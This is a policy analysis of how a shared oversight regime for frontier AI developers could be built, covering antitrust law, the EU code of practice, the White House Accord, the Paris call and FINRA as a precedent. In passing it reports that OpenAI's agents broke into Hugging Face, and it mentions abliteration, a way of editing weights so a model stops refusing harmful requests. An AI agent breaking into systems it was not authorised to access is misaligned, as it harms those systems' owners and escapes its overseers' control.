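Security of model weights is a harder case, but this duty should stay in the core without a lapse clause. Although A's precautions achieve little while C guards an equally capable model badly, C may fall behind next year, and A can't recall weights stolen in the meantime.

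The core can include start conditions, and duties that apply only above a certain level of capability, without losing its substance. At the higher levels, a lapse clause on pace should take effect only when an independent evaluator confirms that the rival has fallen short. It should release A only as far as necessary, as OpenAI's clause does by keeping OpenAI's safeguards above the rival's. A's duty should return when the rival complies. A might still refuse to join on these terms if the core were burdensome, which is another reason to keep it narrow.

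### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to fix prices or restrict output as illegal whatever its effects. If a restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. A pacing agreement could count as a restriction of output. Holland & Knight expects a court to view developers more favorably if they jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables.

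A safety motive may not protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would encourage cheap, dangerous work, and that banning it protected the public. The Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful. Developers that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

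The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If a venture's members have notified the government, a successful plaintiff generally recovers only its actual losses, rather than three times that amount as under the Sherman Act. But the Act's definition of a venture excludes most agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture. A and B could use the Act to study together how to detect deception in models, but probably not to agree that neither will train a larger model.

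In guidelines from 2000, federal agencies also presumed that a research venture was lawful if at least three comparable, independent research efforts remained outside it, as ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2024, and by July 2026 they were working on an update, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Even if the presumption returns, it will be least useful to a regime that succeeds in including every frontier developer, because no independent efforts will remain outside it.

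A conditional promise is legally riskier than an unconditional one because it can look like an offer to collude. In 2004 Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, told analysts on a public call that it would stop undercutting its only rival, but would return to low prices if the rival did not do the same. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. An AI developer's pledge to slow down that lapses unless a rival follows has the same structure, although the Valassis case concerned prices.

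*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark, in his call for coordination, that some coordination would need an antitrust waiver.

Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust experts, suggest that developers could avoid the antitrust problem by each signing a separate agreement with the same third party. That may not be enough. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers one by one to limit their sales to discount warehouse clubs. Each maker was willing to do so only if its competitors did too, and the court accepted that this amounted to an agreement among the makers. A court could draw the same conclusion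 if two developers each sign with an auditor on condition that the other does.

### The view that no exemption is needed

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The term "moat-digging" comes from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who suspects that the companies want regulation and an exemption to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

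Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects other sceptical statements from current and former officials. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, has offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law.

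Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) likewise opposed an exemption but would welcome official guidance. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought it unwise for the agencies to weigh safety against lost competition, since they would then have to consider every other social goal anyone proposed.

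These arguments are convincing for incident reports, joint testing and warnings about thieves, but less so for agreements between developers on how fast to move. As Mondaq points out, each company may slow down on its own, but the 2014 statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the speed of development. The officials have mostly defended cooperation that is already lawful.

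Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. A court may find the letter persuasive, but customers could still sue. In September 2026 the department was reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety cooperation. It announced AI guidance on 3 December, which STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes as covering how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance programmes. The guidance does not cover whether A and B may agree to slow down.

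Until Congress or a court settles the question, a regime should keep any promise about pace in a separate agreement, so that if a court struck it down, the core duties on security, testing and incident reports would still apply.

### Lower obligations that expired on schedule

The Montreal Protocol put developing countries on a lower level for a limited time. A developing country could delay its reductions by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kg per person per year of the original controlled chemicals, which included the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. This limit kept countries with large CFC markets from using the delay to expand those markets.

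Richer countries had to stop producing and consuming CFCs by 1 January 1996, apart from a few essential uses. Countries with the delay had to freeze their consumption from July 1999 at its average for 1995 to 1997. They then had to cut it from that average by 50% by 2005, 85% by 2007 and 100% by 2010. The final gap was fourteen years because the richer countries had brought their deadline forward from 2000. The gap between levels in an AI regime would probably widen in the same way if the rules at A's level became stricter while C was still catching up.

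Trade measures penalized countries that stayed outside the treaty altogether. Members banned CFC imports from non-members starting in 1990 and CFC exports to them starting in 1993. They later restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these measures by showing that it met the treaty's limits. A country that joined at the lower level kept its access to members' markets, so joining was better than staying out even before it had to make any reductions.

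The treaty's fund for developing countries dates from 1990. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Under the amended treaty, a developing country that had not received enough help could say so, and the members would then decide what to do before treating it as in breach. Its duties therefore depended partly on whether the richer members provided enough help.

The lower level for CFCs ended in 2010, as planned, with small exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers. But checks were still needed after the deadline. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which was banned, had been rising for several years, and a 2019 study traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. Scientists had found the problem by measuring the air, but nobody can use a similar method to check an AI model that a developer keeps on its own servers.

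It also helped the treaty that industry was developing substitutes for CFCs and that governments could stop shipments at a border. Fourteen years would be far too long for AI, so C's interim steps would have to be months apart. The useful parts of the precedent are the limit on who may use the lower level, the fixed dates, the help, and the penalties for staying outside.

### Rules for moving up, down and out

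As PESCO's experience suggests, a developer should enter a level only after showing that it already meets that level's duties. Before B joins A's level, for example, evaluators could work inside B for three months and confirm that they received the access B had agreed to give. The lower level also needs an entry test. C should qualify for that level only while its best model remains below a published capability limit.

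If C passes that limit, it needs a deadline for moving up. A regime might give it one month to list its internal models, three months to let evaluators test them and nine months to meet all of B's duties. If C missed the last deadline, it would automatically lose the benefits of membership. An independent body could grant one extension if C lacked staff or equipment, but not because C disliked the duty. Without an enforced deadline, C could remain in transition indefinitely, as Sweden has with the euro. C should still meet some duties immediately. If its new model could do irreversible damage, C should pause its use until the basic safeguards are in place.

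Moving down a level should require advance notice. At present, Anthropic need only publish a changed policy on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. A regime could require six months' notice and keep A's existing duties in force for every model it has already begun to train. Any investigation under way would continue, so A could not escape a bad finding by stepping down. A should give its notice to the independent body, which would publish it, so that A does not negotiate its departure privately with B. The notice period would also give the body time to persuade A to stay, since one developer's stepping down can lead its rivals to follow.

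Suspension should take away a member's benefits but leave its duties in place. Suspending C from everything would remove its inspectors as well as its label. The Montreal Protocol's members can respond to a breach by offering help, issuing a formal caution or suspending rights and privileges. When Russia announced in 1995 that it could not meet the deadline for CFCs, they restricted its exports and tied aid to its progress, and Russia ended production in 2000. A suspended AI developer could return after passing a stricter test than the one it had failed, much as Alaga and Schuett propose for paused models.

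A member must also be able to leave, or few would join. The Montreal Protocol lets a state withdraw with one year's notice, starting four years after it takes on its first duties, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. For AI developers, a year's notice would cover most models a member was training when it decided to leave. Some duties should continue after that, including protecting other members' secrets and reporting incidents involving models trained during membership. A company that has left has little reason to comply, so members could pay a deposit on joining and get it back only after meeting these duties.

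A large member's departure can also mean that a start condition is no longer met. Suppose promises to slow down took effect when members held two thirds of frontier computing power. If a member with a quarter of all frontier computing power leaves, the remaining members may fall below the threshold. Their promises to slow down could then lapse after a fixed period, but their core duties should remain in force.

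## Agreements that AI developers have joined to different degrees

Among existing agreements, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to graduated participation by AI developers. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, like the ones behind ChatGPT. A company can sign all three of the code's chapters, some of them or none. The AI Act, the law behind the code, applies to every company that offers general-purpose models in the EU, whether or not it has signed.

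### The chapters and the law behind them

Article 53 of the AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give other companies the information they need to build on the model, have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

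The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 places four further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also protect the model and the computers that hold it.

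The code turns these broad duties into specific steps. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the transparency and copyright chapters help companies comply with Article 53, and the safety and security chapter helps them comply with Article 55. Few companies have models advanced enough for the safety and security chapter to be relevant.

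A company that signs the safety chapter must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and reports to the AI Office on each model it puts on the market. It must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten days for a death.

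Developer B already does much of this. Developer A goes further by giving evaluators a continuing place inside the company, which the chapter does not require.

### What signing changes

A signatory can show that it obeys the Act by following the code, which gives it more legal certainty and less paperwork. The Commission can also count a company's commitments under the code in its favour when it sets a fine. Signing alone does not show compliance, because the company must also do what the code describes. A company that withdraws from the code must still obey the Act.

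Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. The code leaves some questions open, such as which outside evaluators are qualified, and companies that discuss these questions regularly with the regulator have a better chance of influencing the answers. Because the same companies have to follow the answers, they might gradually persuade the regulator to accept lower standards. The AI Office's role as chair offers some protection against this.

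In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission said it expects companies that don't sign the code to report how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's and explaining any gaps. These companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about them.

### Full signatories, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers

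In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It had listed 28 in April. Since then, AI Studio Delta had joined, and eight companies, among them Lawise and Cyber Institute, were no longer listed. None of the eight was a frontier developer. The Commission gave no reason for the change.

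Both totals overstate how many companies do anything under the safety chapter. A small firm without an advanced model can sign it and have no duties unless it trains one. Its signature still has some value as a conditional commitment, but it shouldn't count as much as Google's.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the most demanding of the code's three, so it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. In July 2025 it said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach.

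Meta refused the whole code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code does go beyond the Act in some details. For example, Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models, and the code adds that independent outsiders should normally take part. Meta has to satisfy the Commission by other means on everything the code covers, including safety.

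No major Chinese developer appears on the Commission's list, so DeepSeek and Alibaba are formally in the same position as Meta. The Act applies to them if they offer their models in the EU, and a foreign provider of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative there. In practice, the Commission has far less influence over a company that publishes its weights for free and earns little in Europe. It can order the company to withdraw a model from the European market, but people who have already downloaded the weights will keep them. The Commission can more easily fine Meta, which has a large advertising business in Europe.

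### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is €1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million.

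The Commission promised signatories leniency for the first year, which is now over. If a company had signed but not yet carried out every commitment, the AI Office would assume good faith and help it comply. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This covers Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025, but not Meta's newer models.

By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months. A company facing a fine has the right to see the Commission's case and reply to it, so a disputed case could easily last longer than that. The number of fines so far is therefore a poor guide to how strictly the Commission will enforce the law.

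### Whether partial signature has weakened the law

xAI's legal duties did not shrink when it left out two chapters. The Act still requires it to document its models and respect copyright, and refusing the code may bring it more questions from the regulator. This is the main difference from the voluntary programmes for chemical companies and electricity utilities, where a company that did little faced no other rule.

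Partial signature could also weaken the law if full signatories followed the example of xAI or Meta. The two lists show no sign of this among large developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were full signatories in April 2026 and still were in September, more than a year after Meta's refusal. However, the period before August 2026 provides little evidence, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

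The greater danger is that the Commission may accept weak "alternative adequate means". Suppose Meta offers to test its models with its own staff only, and the Commission agrees that this satisfies Article 55. OpenAI would then be paying for outside evaluators that Meta could do without, and would have a good reason to withdraw from the safety chapter. The Commission could prevent this by requiring alternatives to achieve as much as the code does, and by publishing its reasons whenever it accepts one. The Act also allows it to take the stronger step of giving an approved code general validity throughout the EU.

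Reluctant companies may have had more influence before anyone signed. An early draft of the code included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory to the safety chapter had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks to consider, and members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested. It is hard to prove that companies' reluctance caused the change, but the drafters needed signatures, which gave companies that might not sign bargaining power.

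The code may also have required little that was new. In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the safety measures in the third draft with public documents from more than a dozen AI companies, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. They caution that this doesn't establish legal compliance, and a company may describe a practice without following it consistently. Still, by the definition of depth that Downs and colleagues used for treaties, much of the code may have been shallow for the leading developers. If so, its main contribution would be to make it harder for them to stop practices they had already adopted.

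So far, partial signature does not appear to have weakened the binding law. That could change if the Commission accepts a weak alternative way of complying. For a regime covering A, B and C, the code suggests that members can safely choose among optional chapters if a separate authority enforces the underlying duties. Without the AI Act, xAI's partial signature would exempt it from two of the code's three chapters, and Meta's refusal to sign would leave it with no duties.

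### The White House Accord

No such law backs the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump presented on 29 September 2026. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Later reports replace xAI with SpaceX, which had acquired it that February.

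The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including on cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the safeguards operate as intended.
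- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls and receives reports from both sets of reviewers.

Banks use a similar arrangement, in which each layer checks the one before it. The weakness for AI developers is that each company largely decides what its own controls must achieve. If a developer sets a lenient limit on hacking by its agents, an honest auditor could confirm that the company met that limit, and the board could receive a favourable report about a dangerous system. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might solve this problem. That work could overlap with that of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, the self-regulatory body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning.

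The accord's terms are the same for Nvidia, a chip maker, as for OpenAI. Microsoft and the chip maker AMD were among the companies that came to the White House but did not sign. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended, as did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

On 3 December the administration and the six companies set a timetable. By 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place. According to CNA, the companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

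These dates make the accord much easier to check than it was in September, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has an auditor. Anthropic may already meet that condition, because the accord accepts an evaluator and METR is working inside the company. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, so they may have little to measure a company against at first. CNA reports no date for publishing the auditors' findings.

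### What happens if a company breaks the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and nobody can enforce it directly in court, but it leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

Until then, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) offers the most likely route to enforcement. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which may include a company falsely telling the public that it has hired an independent auditor. The FTC has applied this law to voluntary programmes before. Under Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two successive agreements with the EU, American companies could declare that they protected Europeans' personal data to a certain standard. The FTC brought cases against several companies that still claimed to be members after letting their certification lapse.

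A case over the accord would be harder to win. The FTC would have to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. The statement "We have an external auditor" is either true or false, but a company that says it "will aim" to hold a meeting has not clearly deceived anyone if the meeting never happens. A first offence also usually leads to an order to stop, with fines only if the company later breaks the order. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking that order.

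This kind of enforcement also discourages specific promises. If developer A publicly promises evaluators access to every internal model, the FTC can test that statement. Developer C, which says only that it takes safety seriously, runs almost no risk. A regime that relied on the FTC alone would therefore place the greatest legal risk on its most committed members. It could lessen the problem by having all members at a given level make the same specific statement, so that none could reduce its risk with vaguer wording.

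### The Paris call

Six weeks after the White House Accord, governments and companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. Unlike the accord, the call gives duties to states as well as companies, and it divides those duties by each party's role.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by Government.nl, says that governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and set up a public repository for them. Governments will offer confidential channels for employees and others to report serious risks.

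Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". Including internal use goes further than developer B's promise, which covers only models B is about to release. The words "within their control" make the promise possible for signatories such as Mistral AI, which publishes some of its models' weights. Developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of editing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but the text doesn't specify what they must do about it.

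Other promises are weaker than they first appear. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so OpenAI could satisfy this commitment with the assessors it already has. The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which requires little in a country that has no such standards. They also "recognize the value" of stronger incident reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help, but this does not require any company to report anything.

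The repository would be the most useful addition to shared oversight. If developers published their results in a standard format, outsiders could at least see which tests each company had run. Each entry should also record how much access the evaluators had.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA also thinks the call lacks enforcement power, and she adds that the signatories share no limits on risk. Without a common limit, each company can publish its results and still decide for itself whether they are bad enough to stop.

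### Who signed the Paris call

Reports give different numbers of companies. Libnanews mentions seven, which is probably the number that attended, since ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), citing the French presidency, reports that executives from seven companies took part in the meeting. Stanciuc counts ten signatories, the same number as in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government's list has nine because it leaves out the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

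The Dutch list is probably more recent. It names nine states, while the Canadian one names six and notes that the list is still changing. The Dutch text also calls for results on "verification", as does the French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The Canadian text does not include that word. Nine companies appear on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list, and it is unclear whether it withdrew or the Dutch government omitted it by mistake.

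Three states, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, appear only on the Dutch list. The United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Google and Meta are also missing from the lists, as BetaKit reported, and so are xAI and Amazon.

Google's absence from the Paris call is only weak evidence that it is less willing to accept oversight. It signed the whole EU code, which is far more specific than the call and is backed by a regulator. Google may have had political reasons not to sign the call, since the US government did not, but OpenAI and Anthropic are also US companies and signed anyway.

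### Which developers joined which agreements

The table also includes two older pledges. Companies made one to the White House in 2023 and the other at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

| Developer | EU code | White House Accord (2026) | Paris call (2026) | White House pledge (2023) | Seoul pledge (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All chapters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | All chapters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
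| Google | All chapters | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | All chapters | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | All chapters | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | All chapters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | All chapters | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Safety and security only | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, later |
| Zhipu AI | No | No | No | No | Yes |
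| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | No | No | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI joined all five agreements. The other developers cannot be neatly ranked by commitment. Meta signed the White House Accord but not the EU code, while Microsoft did the reverse. The agreements therefore do not form levels of participation. They share no core commitments, so signing the Paris call does not commit a company to anything in the White House Accord.

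The number of agreements a company has signed is also a misleading measure of its commitments. A frontier developer that signs only the EU code's safety chapter commits to more than one that signs both the accord and the Paris call. DeepSeek and Alibaba have signed none of the five, but they joined a separate set of safety commitments from a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024. A regime that assigns companies to levels should look at each duty they already carry out and ignore how many declarations they have signed.

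The three recent agreements all call for some outside check, but an evaluator under the EU code tests a model, an auditor under the accord may examine only a company's controls, and the Paris call leaves the choice largely to the developer. A common regime could make an outside check its minimum requirement, though the drafters would have to specify what the outsider may see.

### How companies kept earlier pledges

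In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing models internally and externally before release, sharing information about risks and protecting unreleased model weights. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into detailed criteria and scores all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

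A zero in this study means a company disclosed nothing that earned a point. The company might still have excellent security and keep it private, partly because details could help a thief. A high score does not prove that a company is safe either. OpenAI scored highest in 2025, and its agents broke into Hugging Face the following year. The low security scores do show that outsiders could not tell whether most companies had kept one of their most important promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

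The Seoul pledge was more specific. Sixteen companies signed it in May 2024, and four joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would define the point at which a model's risks became intolerable. If a company couldn't keep the risks below that point, it would not develop or deploy the model.

By late 2025 twelve companies had published a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most frameworks did not put a number on the risk the company would tolerate or specify which capabilities would make it pause development.

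These criteria are stricter than anything the companies promised in Seoul, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company broke 65% of its pledge. The study also grades companies' documents, not their conduct. Several of its researchers work for SaferAI, which advocates stronger risk management and has endorsed the Paris call. A framework combining the best practice already found in any of the twelve would score 52%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other. This is probably the study's most useful result for a common regime.

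Some companies were also late. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework and said the final version would follow within three months, but it came out only in August. Google released an early version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge, while Google maintained that it was keeping its commitments. The pledge called for public transparency but set no deadline for each model, and its signatories had not given anyone authority to settle the dispute.

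## Proposed designs for shared oversight of AI development

Most proposals for overseeing several AI developers together set a threshold, such as a certain amount of computing power, and give every developer above it the same duties. To use one of these proposals for A, B and C, drafters would have to add levels of participation themselves. They would also have to look at which duties the proposal makes core, what members gain, who votes, who checks, and how members move up, down or out.

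### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would test the most capable AI models before companies release them. The Straits Times reports that he wanted industry to provide most of its funding, because it would need skilled staff and substantial computing power. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

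OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei published his September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that their initial plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to find a consensus within the industry before the government became involved, and they decided to go ahead alone.

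The authority still appears to be a plan, although one news aggregator describes it as already launched. In late September, The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and the working group was still considering candidates for chief executive. On 30 November, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed a "starting point" for shared safety standards and treated them as not yet set.

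Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four tasks for the proposed authority. It would support outside organisations that test models before deployment, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors, and define what the companies' voluntary commitments mean in practice. The last task may be the most useful, because OpenAI and Anthropic both promised evaluators employee-like access and then granted very different things. A common definition would have made it harder for them to differ so much.

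The working group disagrees about whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members think it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

The plan has no levels of participation, and the founders have not settled who may join or what members must do. They also have not said how members would vote, what they would gain or how they could leave. Stan found no account of the authority's enforcement powers. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models will probably stay outside the first round of evaluations, but could come under the standards later if their models become capable enough. A private body can't enforce that capability threshold, because Meta could ignore a declaration that its newest model needs an evaluation.

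Adding levels would not be difficult. Incident reporting could be core, testing by qualified auditors could form B's level, and embedded evaluators could form A's. This is an inference from the planned tasks, and the three companies have not proposed such levels.

### How FINRA binds brokers

A firm that wants to trade shares for the American public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and in nearly every case join FINRA. FINRA writes detailed rules for more than 3,000 firms, examines them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Because the law requires membership, expulsion ends a firm's business with the public. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them. It also hears appeals from firms FINRA has punished, and a firm that loses its appeal can go to federal court.

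Membership in the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, was voluntary at first. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations under the SEC's supervision, and the NASD registered the following year. The law let its members refuse outsiders the discounts they gave each other, so a firm that stayed out had to pay the same prices as the public. Many firms joined, but some did not. The SEC regulated those firms directly from the mid-1960s until 1983, when Congress required them to join.

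Unlike NASD in 1939, the planned AI authority would begin without a public supervisor or a law allowing its members to offer outsiders worse terms.

FINRA also has something close to levels of participation. Since 2017, firms that only advise companies on raising money or on mergers have been able to register as "capital acquisition brokers". They follow a shorter rulebook, but may not hold customers' money or trade shares for the public. The lower level is fairly safe to offer because a firm must give up the riskier business to use it. An AI regime could similarly give C fewer duties for as long as C trains no model above a set capability.

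FINRA's rules on expanding and leaving are equally useful. A broker must be examined and approved before it expands its business in any major way. FINRA can also bring a complaint against a firm for up to two years after it resigns, which stops firms from escaping punishment by leaving.

Without a public regulator, C could decline to join, or could leave as soon as it faced a penalty. Nobody outside the industry would approve the rules, hear C's appeal or investigate the authority itself. The SEC used that last power over NASD in the 1990s. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at their customers' expense. The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that NASD, under the dealers' influence,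 had failed to enforce its rules. It censured NASD, which agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement. The SEC had not prevented the failure, but it could correct it. No agency would have comparable power over the AI authority if it overlooked something that suited its founders.

In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably may not expel a broker before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because a private body would otherwise decide alone who may stay in business. If membership in an AI oversight body were compulsory, Congress would need to provide the same kind of review for developers facing expulsion.

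### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each frontier company admits embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei writes that the steps need not come strictly in this order. He wants companies to pace progress rather than halt it, taking long enough to make each model safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have.

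The steps are stages for the whole industry, and Amodei does not provide for a single company choosing a lower level. A company that admitted evaluators but refused to coordinate would in effect have done so, though this is an inference.

His sequel turns part of the plan into an outline for a law. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he names five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

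- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives them roughly employee-like access.
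- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company must wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve later models.
- **Pacing.** The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

On the last point, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as favouring a block on models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

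Under such a law, every duty would be core, with no levels of participation. Congress would make the rules, and the benefit of complying would be permission to operate. A frontier developer could escape the duties only if it stopped training frontier models. C would have to accept embedded evaluators, which it currently refuses, and all three developers would have to accept limits on pace.

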